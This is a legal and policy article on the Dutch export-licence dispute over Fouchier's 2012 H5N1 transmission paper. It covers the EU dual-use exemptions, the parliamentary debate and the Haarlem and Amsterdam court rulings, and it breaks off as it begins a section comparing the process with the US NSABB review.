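# The Dutch Export Licence for Ron Fouchier's H5N1 Paper: The Court Cases and the US Biosecurity Board's Review

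## The H5N1 papers and the rules on exporting knowledge

In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center (Erasmus MC) in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to send a research paper to the American journal *Science*. The paper described a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence three days later. Erasmus MC then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. It lost in 2013, and in 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling without deciding whether he had needed the licence. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European government had previously required an export permit for submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

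### The virus and the two research projects

H5N1 is a type of influenza that mostly infects birds. Scientists have known since 1997 that it can also infect people, and from 2003 it spread from Southeast Asia to much of the world. Charatsis notes in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that almost everyone who has caught it had been close to infected birds or places they had contaminated. The virus does not pass easily between people, which may be why it has not caused a pandemic.

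By the spring of 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had received reports of 602 human cases, roughly 60% of them fatal, according to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing*. The Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, used the same percentage in a letter to parliament of 17 February 2012, which is in the Dutch lower house's file on bird flu (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). The percentage covers only confirmed cases, so it leaves out people with mild infections who never took a laboratory test. Enemark thinks the true proportion is probably much lower. If nine people had survived unrecorded for every case on the WHO's list, the rate would be 6%. Nobody knew the real rate, and this uncertainty caused much of the disagreement about how dangerous the research was.

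Two teams separately studied whether H5N1 could become airborne among mammals. Fouchier led one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist with posts at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*. Both teams used ferrets, whose respiratory system resembles that of humans, and found that an altered H5N1 could spread through the air from one animal to another. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the Cambridge researcher Derek Smith also wrote a third paper together, on how likely such a virus was to arise in nature. In April 2012, Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer that this paper also needed an export licence.

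The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded the Rotterdam work. It had contracted Erasmus MC's virology department to do research to support the US plan for pandemic influenza, according to Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The department had been considering work on transmissibility since 1997, before the contract.

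Because the research had American funding, the laboratory had to comply with US as well as Dutch law. US inspectors had last visited in February 2011. The Dutch authorities had also issued a permit for genetically modifying the virus, based on an assessment of safety for people and the environment. Schippers told the Tweede Kamer that this assessment did not consider whether the research was desirable or whether the results should be published. The Netherlands had no comparable permit system designed for scientific papers.

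The NIH could consult the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee that the US health department set up in 2005 to advise the government on matters such as research that others could misuse. The board can only advise, not forbid publication.

People who valued the ferret result mostly valued it for surveillance. Health agencies collect virus samples from birds and patients, and they can look for the genetic changes that matter if they know which ones those are. In a television interview quoted by Enemark, Fouchier argued that detecting such changes early would let teams go to the outbreak and try to eradicate the virus there. Even if that failed, he argued, the world would have gained months to test vaccines and drugs. Dutch ministers reported to the Tweede Kamer that participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012 had agreed that the studies had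 produced important information for surveillance.

Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, doubted that anyone could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, and he thought the existing vaccines and drugs were inadequate even if someone did. This is a serious objection, because a warning is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it. But it concerns surveillance as it was in 2012, and better surveillance would answer it. Other critics argued that a virus might not behave in the wild as it had in the laboratory, so watching for the same changes could mislead.

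Part of the fear was that laboratories less careful than Rotterdam's might repeat the work from the published description and have an accident. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, whom Enemark cites, put the chance that a scientist somewhere would be accidentally infected over ten years at close to 20%. Export law instead addresses the risk that a state or a terrorist group might use the paper as instructions for a weapon. How well a paper can serve that purpose is uncertain. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found, in work on the spread of biological weapons, that an organisation's make-up and management greatly affect what it can do with knowledge it has acquired, and that both are hard to transfer.

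Schippers wrote that the altered H5N1 virus was still highly pathogenic, meaning it could cause severe disease. But none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, and virologists disagreed about whether it would be as contagious or as harmful in people as in ferrets.

### From the weapons treaty to the export list

The licence requirement comes from a chain of rules that begins with a disarmament treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Under Article III, states also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce anyone to make or acquire them.

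Article X, by contrast, obliges states to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. It also gives them a right to take part in that exchange, according to the treaty text reproduced by NTI. A paper on a dangerous virus can therefore fall under both articles. The difference between them lies in the recipient's purpose, and nobody can check the purposes of a journal's readers. The tension between the articles also has a political history. Enemark describes many developed countries' reluctance to share some kinds of biotechnology with developing ones as a long-standing sign of distrust.

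In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to set up and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including export controls on "related materials". These are materials, including technology, that are covered by existing treaties and arrangements or appear on national control lists. The resolution has no list of its own. In her February letter, Schippers described it as aimed particularly at the risk that terrorists, and not only states, might obtain such weapons.

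For biology, the list comes from the Australia Group, whose member states have coordinated their controls on chemical and biological exports since 1984. They keep common lists of agents and equipment and informally commit to controlling those items under national law. Each state judges licence applications itself, using shared guidelines. In 2002 the group decided to also control "the intangible transfer of information and knowledge". This was a large step because gene synthesis and genetic engineering increasingly let laboratories make a virus from a description, when they once had to obtain a sample.

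The European Union made these commitments binding law through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), the Dual-Use Regulation. "Dual-use" means usable for both civil and military purposes. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law. EU Monitor's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) lists this one as in effect from 27 August 2009 to 8 September 2021. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 then replaced it.

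Its central rule, in Article 3, requires anyone who exports an item listed in Annex I to get an authorisation from the authorities of the country where the exporter is established. Annex I combines the lists of the Australia Group and several similar bodies. According to Charatsis, the two entries that mattered for Fouchier were 1C352, which covered the virus, and 1E001, which covers technology related to it.

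Exporting a listed item requires a licence whatever the exporter's intentions, so a scientist with wholly peaceful aims needs one just as a trader does. The licensing authority considers the purpose when it decides on the application. For unlisted items, the need for a licence generally depends on whether someone may use them for weapons or for certain military ends.

### How an e-mail became an export

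Article 2 of the regulation defines "export" to include both goods leaving through customs and the transmission of software or technology by fax, telephone, e-mail or any other electronic means to a destination outside the EU. It also covers making such material available electronically to people outside the EU and describing the technology over the telephone. The exporter is the person or organisation that decides to transmit. A researcher in Rotterdam who e-mails a manuscript containing controlled technology to an editor in the United States is therefore an exporter.

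A message to a colleague in another EU country is not an export under this definition. Article 7 also excludes any transmission of technology that involves people crossing a border. On its face, this means a scientist could fly to Boston and explain a method in person without exporting anything, but would need a licence to e-mail the same explanation there.

Whether a manuscript contains controlled technology also depends on definitions in Annex I, which defines "technology" as "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of goods", in the form of technical data or technical assistance. "Development" includes design, prototypes and pilot production, and "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair, so these engineering terms need interpretation when applied to a virus. The controls cover only "required" technology, the portion "peculiarly responsible"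 for giving the listed item its controlled characteristics. That wording seems to exempt a paper's general discussion but cover its detailed methods. The Dutch ministers took much the same view, telling the Tweede Kamer that the licence duty covered detailed information about developing or producing the listed micro-organisms.

A general note in Annex I exempts some technology from control, including information "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The lawsuit was about the first two exemptions.

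Technology is in the public domain if it has been made "available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a copyrighted article can still qualify.

The regulation defines basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work "undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental ..." or of observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The words "principally" and "primarily" allow for mixed motives, but the regulation has no test for weighing them. It also does not specify whether the aim is that of a whole research programme or of each experiment within it.

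Charatsis traces this definition to the *Frascati Manual*, a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for measuring the money and staff that countries devote to research. The manual classifies research for statistics, where a doubtful case does little harm. It also has a middle category, "oriented" basic research, which scientists do in the expectation that it will help to solve present or future problems. The regulation adopted the general definition but left out this category.

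### Timeline

Sources give different dates for the appeal ruling. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives 15 July 2015, while Enemark gives 18 June. According to a note in Charatsis, the judgment appeared on the Dutch judiciary's website on 15 July. The list below uses 15 July.

- **11–14 September 2011:** Fouchier announces his result at an influenza conference in Malta.
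- **October 2011:** The NIH refers his manuscript to the NSABB.
- **20 December 2011:** The NSABB recommends redacted publication of both papers, without the details that others would need to repeat the work.
- **20 January 2012:** Fouchier, Kawaoka and 39 other researchers agree to suspend their H5N1 research for 60 days, Tu reports.
- **16–17 February 2012:** A WHO meeting in Geneva favours full publication; the Dutch government has licensed the sharing of details there, under strict conditions.
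- **7 March 2012:** Dutch ministers tell the Tweede Kamer that sending detailed information about the virus out of the EU requires a licence.
- **8 March 2012:** Committees of the Tweede Kamer debate the matter with three members of the government.
- **30 March 2012:** The NSABB, after reading revised manuscripts, recommends publication of both papers.
- **Early April 2012:** The Dutch government informs Fouchier that he needs a licence to publish.
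- **20 April 2012:** The US government accepts that advice.
- **23 April 2012:** The Dutch government holds an international expert meeting in The Hague.
- **24 April 2012:** Fouchier applies for the licence, WKAR (2012) reports.
- **27 April 2012:** State Secretary Henk Bleker informs the Tweede Kamer that he has decided to grant it.
- **2 May 2012:** *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper.
- **June 2012:** *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper.
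- **December 2012:** The Dutch government rejects Erasmus MC's formal objection to the licence requirement.
- **20 September 2013:** The District Court of North Holland, in Haarlem, rules for the government.
- **15 July 2015:** The Amsterdam Court of Appeal annuls that ruling on procedural grounds.

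## The Dutch government's case for requiring a licence

The Dutch authorities had assessed only the safety of the H5N1 research before approving it. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for export licences, told the Tweede Kamer on 8 March 2012 that officials did not judge the ethics of the work or its value to society. The hospital was mainly responsible for guarding the virus against theft, and no specific law set requirements for this.

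Six members of the government shared responsibility for the affair, which led Mulder, a member of parliament, to remark that if six people were responsible, nobody was. The Netherlands had no equivalent of the NSABB, and Schippers, the health minister, told parliament that she felt uncomfortable looking to an American board instead. She wanted an international body, worldwide if possible and otherwise European, but did not yet know who should sit on it or whether it should assess research before it began or after it had produced results.

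Dutch law was stricter about nuclear research than about flu research. Ormel, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, had been pressing the government about the H5N1 work since November. In reply to his written questions, Schippers said that a decree under the Nuclear Energy Act kept sensitive nuclear information confidential, including research results, and that exporting nuclear technology also required a licence (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2012). According to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (The Trench, 2015), many Dutch officials wanted to block publication of the flu paper outright but had no legal means of doing so, and export control was their only way to assess the manuscript's risks.

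The licence was to some extent improvised. In September 2012 the government admitted to the Tweede Kamer that it had no policy for dual-use research at any stage, from application to publication. But the licence requirement came from a regulation the EU had adopted in 2009, two years before Fouchier announced his result.

### Bleker's argument

H5N1 is on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which also covers the technology for modifying it, including technology written down in documents. Bleker argued that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would take listed technology out of the EU and so required a licence.

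He told members that European agreements obliged the government to consider whether the technology could be exported. He also thought it an illusion that export rules could stop every kind of scientific publication, and said this case concerned H5N1 because the virus was on the list. He did not discuss the exemption for basic scientific research. Ministry spokeswoman Cindy Heijdra said in April that the ministry had concluded from a detailed analysis of the legislation that the exemption did not apply, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012).

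The government also had a practical argument, which was probably the better one, that a licence application would require someone answerable to parliament to weigh any proliferation risk from full publication against the health benefits. Health experts had discussed the papers at the WHO meeting in Geneva in February, but without experts on security and non-proliferation. In their letter of 7 March to the Tweede Kamer, the six ministers and state secretaries asked whether there was such a risk and, if so, how it compared with the benefits. They still saw four options: full publication for everyone, full publication for a limited group, partial publication, or none. Gerbrands, a member for the Party for Freedom, made a related complaint that virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers themselves, had dominated the Geneva panel.

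Ivo Opstelten, the minister of security and justice, told the Tweede Kamer that there were no concrete signs of a terrorist threat to the Netherlands, and that a terrorist group was unlikely to be able to make such a weapon with the knowledge then available. This seems to weaken the case for a licence, although the paper would have added to that knowledge. Van Gerven, a Socialist member who wanted full publication, cited a virologist at Wageningen who had said that an amateur could not make the virus in an afternoon. Ormel answered that Fouchier himself had told *The New York Times* that it took only a few mutations. Neither point settles how large the risk was, and a short list of mutations may still be hard to use without a specialised laboratory.

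The reach of Bleker's argument is easiest to see by following one manuscript to three destinations.

If Fouchier e-mailed the paper to *Science*, the export would happen when he sent it, before any editor had decided whether to publish it. So the ministers told the Tweede Kamer on 19 April that he needed the licence before he could offer the paper to the journal. Fouchier argued that once *Science* had the paper, the First Amendment to the US constitution would protect the journal's right to publish it, and the Dutch government could no longer prevent publication.

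If Fouchier sent the manuscript to a Dutch journal instead, it would not leave the EU at that point, but Bleker still counted this as an export, at least for the time being, because a publication reaches far more people than those in the Netherlands or the EU. He admitted that the point was debatable and said, having discussed it with his German and British colleagues, among others, that opinions differed, but he kept to his position. Otherwise, Fouchier could have avoided the licence by choosing a journal based in the EU, such as *Nature*, which was in London when the UK was still a member. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped to write the Dutch biosecurity code for scientists, told The Trench that publishing in a Dutch journal should formally need no licence, but that one might be necessary after all because the contents would spread around the world within minutes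 or days.

Ormel found the idea clever but doubted that the government could restrict scientific publications in this way. If publication was export, he said, a scientist would need a licence wherever the work was published, even in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper. His example exposes a weakness in the government's case, because if printing something in Barneveld is an export, the word no longer has much to do with borders, and the licence becomes a permit to publish. Bleker replied that only listed subjects such as H5N1 were at issue. That limits how many papers need a licence, but it does not explain why a local publication is an export.

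Ormel pointed out that Fouchier had already shared parts of the work at an international congress, and asked whether he had broken the law. Bleker said that this was possible but that he could not judge it, and later said that he knew of no such congress. Fouchier had announced his result in Malta, which is in the EU, so a talk to the people in the room was not an export under the regulation's definition. On Bleker's wider view it might have been, since listeners can take what they hear anywhere. The government did require a licence for describing the work in Geneva, which is outside the EU. Bleker did not explain how this fitted with the regulation's exclusion of technology that travels with a person.

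Fouchier became cautious about discussing his work. In early April he attended a meeting in London, which, like Malta, was then in the EU. He apologised there for not going into detail and blamed the Dutch export restrictions, according to NPR's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

### How the ministry would decide

Needing a licence did not mean that the ministry would refuse one. Bleker told the Tweede Kamer that for dual-use goods it examined the end use and the end user: what the recipient would do with the item, and who the recipient was. It judged both by four criteria:

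- safety;
- the risk of spread to unwanted actors;
- the importance to science of free expression;
- public health.

The first two criteria are to be expected in export control. The other two gave Fouchier's side grounds for argument, because they required the ministry to consider the benefits of publishing as well as the dangers.

The examination suits a shipment better than a paper. A vial of virus goes to a specific laboratory, and as Schippers had explained to the Tweede Kamer in February, officials can then check that the stated use is legitimate and attach special conditions to the licence. Anyone may read a journal article, so officials have no specific end user to check. They can only make a general judgement about whether the world is better off with the information public, and Bleker did not say how much weight each criterion would get.

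The licence for the Geneva meeting shows the system working as its designers intended. Bleker allowed the researchers to share the technology with nineteen people, whom the ministry knew by name and position. A Dutch government representative supervised the meeting, and at the end the participants had to hand back any information they had received. The government could not attach conditions like these to an article in *Science*, because it could not know who would read the article or limit what they took away.

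### From the first letter to the licence

In their letter of 7 March, the ministers wrote that if someone applied for a licence to publish, Bleker would weigh the interests of health and science against the security risks. They expected the researchers and journals to hold off publishing in the meantime. Two days later, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Bleker thought he could block publication of the virus "recipe" by refusing a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

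At the end of March the NSABB changed its advice and supported publication. Fouchier still did not send his revised manuscript to *Science*, and he told NPR that export control was the reason. By mid-April he planned to submit it without applying for a licence, after the government's expert meeting on 23 April. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, in remarks CIDRAP News quoted from *Nature*'s news pages. Heijdra said Fouchier could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Another ministry spokesman said the American board's advice would carry weight but the Dutch government would make its own decision.

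In her February letter to the Tweede Kamer, Schippers had also written that the way governments and researchers handled this case would set a precedent for other research and affect how states interpreted the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. If the government had exempted a paper on a listed virus from licensing because its author was eminent and his purpose peaceful, it would have found it harder to demand a licence from the next exporter. This was a good reason to insist on an application even if the ministry expected to approve it.

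Van Gerven called the government's position scientific censorship. On 19 April, in the Tweede Kamer debate *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), he proposed a motion asking the government to lift its "publication ban and export ban". Bleker advised members to reject it. He said that the government had not banned publication, but that exporting the manuscript without a licence was illegal. The government might well grant one, and Fouchier could object and appeal if he disliked the decision. Van Gerven complained that the matter had already dragged on for months. Bleker answered that he could not rush a licence through in a morning, and that the scientist first had to apply. He added that the ministry followed the same procedure for other dual-use products, and that Van Gerven might have many more misgivings about those.

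Bleker was right that a duty to ask permission is not a ban. The government had not refused Fouchier permission, because he had not asked for it. But the duty gave the government the power to refuse, and when members asked in March whether it could stop publication, Bleker answered by describing the licence. People who object to censorship usually object to that power as well as to its use. The government's best defence is that before refusing permission, it had to weigh scientific freedom in the case of a particular paper on a particular listed virus.

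On 26 April, Van Gerven asked to postpone the vote on his motion, so parliament did not vote on it that month (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC*, 2012). Members passed an amended motion from Ormel, which asked the government to work towards international inspection of laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention and to take the initiative for a European scientific advisory board on biosecurity.

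The expert meeting had already taken place on 23 April at the foreign ministry in The Hague. Bleker later told the Tweede Kamer that thirty experts attended, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and Smith, representatives of *Science* and *Nature*, and officials from the WHO, the European Commission and six countries. Indonesia and Vietnam took part because the virus material in the studies came from there. Unlike the Geneva meeting, this one included specialists in security and non-proliferation. The meeting was supposed to help the Dutch government form its own view, and the organisers did not ask the participants for conclusions or recommendations.

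Fouchier had hoped that the government would drop the restriction afterwards, but it told him he still needed a licence. He, the paper's senior authors and the hospital's board decided to apply while disputing that they had to, according to NPR's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). They applied on 24 April. Fouchier told the government not to treat the application as a precedent for future manuscripts, CIDRAP News' *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012) reported. He also said the discussions had given him the impression that the government would grant the licence quickly.

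The licence came on 27 April, three days after the application. That was very little time for the careful weighing Bleker had promised, but officials had done much of the work beforehand. They had held the meeting in The Hague and consulted Dutch experts on science, health and security. In his letter to the Tweede Kamer, Bleker mentioned only two considerations, the NSABB's positive advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The ministry's public announcement, which CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) quotes in English, also listed freedom of research and publication, health, safety, and the views of national and international experts. These are close to the criteria Bleker had set out in March, but he did not explain in the letter how he had balanced them. Fouchier was pleased but not surprised, and said it would have been "strange"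 to refuse the licence after the American board's recommendation.

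## Erasmus MC's case against the licence, and the two court rulings

*Science* published Fouchier's paper in June 2012, but Erasmus MC still wanted a ruling that it had not needed the licence. The hospital called this a point of principle for scientific research, according to DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). The licence had done little harm to this paper, so a ruling mattered mainly for later papers.

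An exporter in the Netherlands who disputes a licensing decision first files an objection with the authority that made it, which then reconsiders the decision. As Charatsis explains, the exporter can then go to the district court in Haarlem, the appeal court in Amsterdam and possibly the Supreme Court. Any of these courts may ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The government rejected Erasmus MC's objection in December 2012, so the hospital sued.

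Both sides agreed that the EU's control list covered H5N1 and technology related to it. They disagreed about the two exemptions, for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain.

### Basic scientific research

Erasmus MC argued that the project met the regulation's definition because it had no specific practical aim and its overall purpose was to learn the genetic principles that govern how H5N1 spreads through the air among mammals.

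The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, arguing for the government, replied that even if the overall purpose was fundamental, the individual stages of the work had practical aims. Fouchier's main manuscript showed which mutations made the virus airborne. The companion paper showed where those mutations already occurred in nature and which strains were closest to having all of them. The ministry argued that this information could help someone produce the virus as a weapon.

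The district court agreed with the ministry. It held that showing how to adapt a flu strain to spread among mammals was a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because letting them do so would undermine the state's duty under Resolution 1540 to counter the spread of biological weapons, Enemark reports.

The ministry's argument about individual stages would exclude too much research from the exemption. A physicist who cools a gas almost to absolute zero has a practical goal in the same sense as a virologist who tries to make a virus airborne. The regulation's definition explicitly includes experimental work, so an experiment's immediate goal can't be enough to make it applied research. The exemption depends on what the research was for. The court could point out that Fouchier's experiment had produced a more transmissible form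 of a listed virus, but that shows only why the technology was sensitive.

Erasmus MC was more vulnerable on the benefits Fouchier had promised for surveillance and vaccines. In an interview on Arms Control Law, the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen said it was "not so coherent" for Fouchier to call the work fundamental in the export dispute but say elsewhere that it was meant to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

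Whether promises like these make research applied depends on the definition. The *Frascati Manual*, the source of the regulation's definition, describes basic research as work "without any particular application or use in view". Fouchier's promises would count against him under that wording. The regulation is looser and excludes from basic research only work directed *primarily* at a *specific* practical aim. Better preparation for pandemics is a practical aim, but a broad one. The H5N1 work also seems to fit well in the manual's category of "oriented" basic research, which the manual still counts as basic.

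Charatsis (2016), in *Interferences between non-proliferation and science*, suggests that both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work could be classed as basic because neither produced patents or had a commercial purpose. This is a weak reason, since public health agencies do plenty of applied research that nobody patents or sells. It is more useful that, according to the manual, governments occasionally classify basic research for security reasons. Basic research can therefore be dangerous, so the danger of the H5N1 papers did not by itself make them applied.

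The court had good reason not to rely on researchers' own labels. As Enemark points out, a scientist might call a project applied to win public funding and basic to avoid export controls. The term "basic research" is also vague. Charatsis cites a study by Jane Calvert and Ben Martin, which drew on interviews with 49 people, mostly scientists and policymakers, and found that they used the term in many different and sometimes conflicting ways. But researchers still have to classify their work first, because they must decide whether to apply for a licence. The court's rule makes sense only if it means that their classification is not final, and it doesn't help them classify their work correctly.

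The US Commerce Department, by contrast, considered that Kawaoka's paper needed no export licence, according to Charatsis, who confirmed this with an official there in 2015. The department reasoned that the work counted as "fundamental research" under US rules because the methods were already public and no commercial or security restrictions prevented publication of the results. It is much easier to check whether such restrictions exist than to establish a scientist's primary aim.

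### The public domain

Erasmus MC's second argument was that the manuscripts relied on methods already in the scientific literature. Researchers had published techniques for genetically modifying flu viruses since 2000, and had identified the relevant mutations in the twentieth century, after earlier pandemics. Fouchier's team had used this public information systematically to find out whether bird flu could spread through the air among mammals. The hospital acknowledged that the team was the first to identify certain mutations that might allow such spread, but said the researchers had again relied on existing knowledge.

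The ministry answered that known methods could still involve new steps and produce new results. It added that the journals' decision to publish the papers showed there was something special about them. The district court again agreed, finding that the researchers had "taken steps and made choices" that led to entirely new outcomes, so the study was not already in the public domain.

The court's reasoning was stronger on this point. The exemption covers technology that someone has already made available, and nobody had published the particular set of changes that made H5N1 airborne in ferrets. A reader could know the possible changes without knowing which combination worked. Fouchier and two colleagues had argued elsewhere that people with bad intentions did not need their manuscript, because methods for making similar viruses were widely available. Enemark replies that a paper also gathers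 scattered information and explains it clearly, so a reader may need much less time and skill.

The ministry's point about the journals is weaker, because the question was whether the instructions for making the virus were new. Journals publish papers because their findings are new, and a finding can be new even when all the technical information in the paper is old.

Erasmus MC's two arguments were also in tension. For the first exemption the hospital had to show that the team was seeking new knowledge, and for the second that the technology was already available. It could reconcile them by saying that the methods were public and the findings were basic research, but the main finding, which mutations made the virus airborne, was also the most useful instruction for anyone who wanted to make an airborne version.

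On the court's reading, the public domain exemption applies once controlled technology has been published, so it can rarely help someone who is publishing it for the first time. Charatsis notes that all the H5N1 papers are now free to read online, so a researcher in Rotterdam no longer needs a licence to e-mail them to anyone.

### The court's use of non-proliferation aims

The district court read both exemptions narrowly because it considered the regulation's main purpose to be preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It drew this purpose from the regulation's introductory recitals, which explain why the EU adopted it and refer to the member states' international commitments, including Resolution 1540.

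The court accepted that licensing could harm science to some extent by delaying papers or restricting access to the most sensitive findings, but it gave priority to monitoring activities that might contribute to proliferation. Erasmus MC had also argued that no other EU country would have required a licence in a similar case, so the rules would apply unevenly. The judges dismissed this as hypothetical and unsubstantiated.

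Courts often use a law's purpose to choose between two plausible readings. The court hardly needed to do so for the public domain exemption, because the definition already supported the same answer. The court relied on the purpose much more for the basic research exemption. The definition had no test for research with mixed aims, so the court resolved the doubt in favour of control.

But the exemption has a purpose too, which Charatsis describes as protecting scientists from undue hindrance and saving officials from large numbers of unnecessary applications. The ruling on basic research was defensible, but a court that gave this purpose more weight could have reached the opposite result from the same definition.

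### The virologists' protest

Fouchier said the verdict had "stunned" him, DutchNews.nl reported. He warned in CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) that hundreds of papers a year would need export permits, because the regulation applied throughout the EU. He also thought the list of pathogens made little sense as a guide to biological weapons.

He did not expect the ruling to affect his plans to study H7N9, a bird flu virus that had caused 135 human cases and 43 deaths in China that year, because the list did not mention it. But the list covers highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and the 2015 version that Charatsis reproduces includes H7 viruses that meet its criteria. Whether an H7N9 paper needed a licence would therefore depend on the strain.

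Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP News that export licences were meant for tangible things that clearly appear on a list, and that it was odd to apply them to a manuscript. Many scientists probably had the same reaction. But the regulation explicitly covers technology sent by e-mail, so his objection was more to the law than to the court's reading of it.

On 16 October 2013 Giorgio Palù (2013), president of the European Society for Virology, wrote to José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission. He warned that the ruling could affect manuscripts on any of the roughly 90 disease-causing agents on the list. Dutch scientists alone published an estimated 100 papers a year on these agents. Licensing supposedly took about eight weeks in easy cases, and research on an outbreak often has to reach other countries quickly. Palù feared "serious delays"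 and thought scientists in countries with strict authorities would be at a disadvantage.

The figure of 100 papers is best read as an upper limit, because it counts papers that deal with listed agents, many of which would not contain the detailed information on development or production that needs a licence. Researchers would still have to check every one of these papers, and even a few eight-week delays could matter during an epidemic.

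Palù also argued that terrorists with the right facilities could use data already in the public domain to make a more powerful weapon, such as smallpox or botulinum toxin. This is relevant to how useful the H5N1 paper would be to them, but not to whether the paper itself was public. He also wrote that studies of this kind are "principally conducted" to guide prevention and treatment and to alert health officials. He meant this as a defence of the research, but it weakened the legal case that the work was basic research, because that depends on new knowledge being the principal aim.

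Erasmus MC had six weeks to appeal and did so on Friday 1 November, exactly six weeks after the ruling, according to the dates in KFF's *ScienceInsider Reports On Dutch Court Case Involving Sensitive Bird Flu Research*.

### The appeal court's ruling

Kanetake, in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, and Enemark both date the appeal judgment to 18 June 2015, so the judges probably decided the case that day and the judiciary published the ruling on 15 July.

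The court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the paper had needed a licence. As Charatsis and Enemark describe it, the reasoning ran as follows:

1. The government had given Erasmus MC a licence to publish, without restrictions or conditions.
2. A legal challenge can succeed only if winning would put the challenger in a better position. Erasmus MC already had everything that it had asked for.
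3. It had suffered no damage apart from its legal costs.
4. It wanted an answer for future papers, but a possible effect on future cases was not enough to justify a ruling.
5. The government should therefore not have considered the objection in 2012, and the district court should not have heard the case.

Erasmus MC lost its appeal, but the appeal court also set aside the district court's ruling against it, because the district court should not have considered the two exemptions.

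The outcome was hard on the hospital. It had applied under protest because sending the manuscript without a licence risked criminal penalties. By obeying the government's instruction, it lost the chance to challenge that instruction, even though the government had treated its objection as admissible. But courts have a good reason to avoid hypothetical cases. A later dispute might involve a different virus, a different kind of experiment or a refused licence, and the judges would know more about what was at stake.

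### What the ruling left in place

According to Arms Control Law, the Dutch government thought the legal process had vindicated its approach, and presented it that way at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in August 2015. Schippers, the health minister, was more careful that October in her answers to a member of parliament's written questions, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015). She wrote that the ruling left the export-control system in place. Researchers still had to check before publication whether they needed a licence.

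Van der Bruggen thought the appeal court had "sidestepped" the substance. In his view, the district court's judgment no longer had any force, and one might even say that the licence requirement was "off the table". But he didn't think scientists could now ignore the requirement. He told Arms Control Law that the common opinion was that the same rules applied as in 2011.

Schippers's statement and van der Bruggen's view are compatible. The appeal court did not change the regulation or the ministry's power to enforce it. The claim of vindication overstates the ruling, because the appeal court annulled the only judgment that had endorsed the government's reading of the exemptions. That 2013 judgment still influences how people describe the law. Kanetake writes in the main text that a Dutch court confirmed the need for a licence, and mentions the annulment only in a footnote.

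A later researcher who wanted a ruling would need something to gain from it. Van der Bruggen said a researcher could go to court after the ministry refused a licence, or before applying for one. A licence with conditions, such as leaving out part of the methods, might also be enough, since the appeal court stressed that Erasmus MC's licence had no conditions. A researcher could also publish without a licence and argue the point if prosecuted, but van der Bruggen doubted that anyone would dare. All these routes are slow. Erasmus MC's dispute lasted about three years, and few scientists would hold back a paper that long to clarify the law.

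In a letter of 19 October 2015 to the Tweede Kamer, the government acknowledged that the question of an export licence arose only at the end of a project. It suggested that researchers who thought their work might be sensitive consult the Ministry of Foreign Affairs early. This could spare them the surprise that Fouchier had in 2012. The ministry's advice would carry great weight, but officials could reconsider it as the research progressed.

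The 2021 regulation that replaced the Dual-Use Regulation kept both exemptions and their definitions, and still treats e-mailing controlled technology out of the EU as an export. In the same year, the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation on how research organisations should set up internal checks for controlled technology.

Enemark wrote in 2017 that it remained unclear whether research on how flu viruses spread counts as basic research, and called on EU governments to agree on guidance. Bleker's claim that publishing a paper in a Dutch journal is also an export is just as uncertain. As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither court had addressed that claim.

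## How the US board's advisory review compared with the Dutch licence

By the time Fouchier applied for his licence in April 2012, the NSABB had reviewed his paper twice and reached opposite conclusions. Its advice was not binding, but the first review delayed two finished papers for months.

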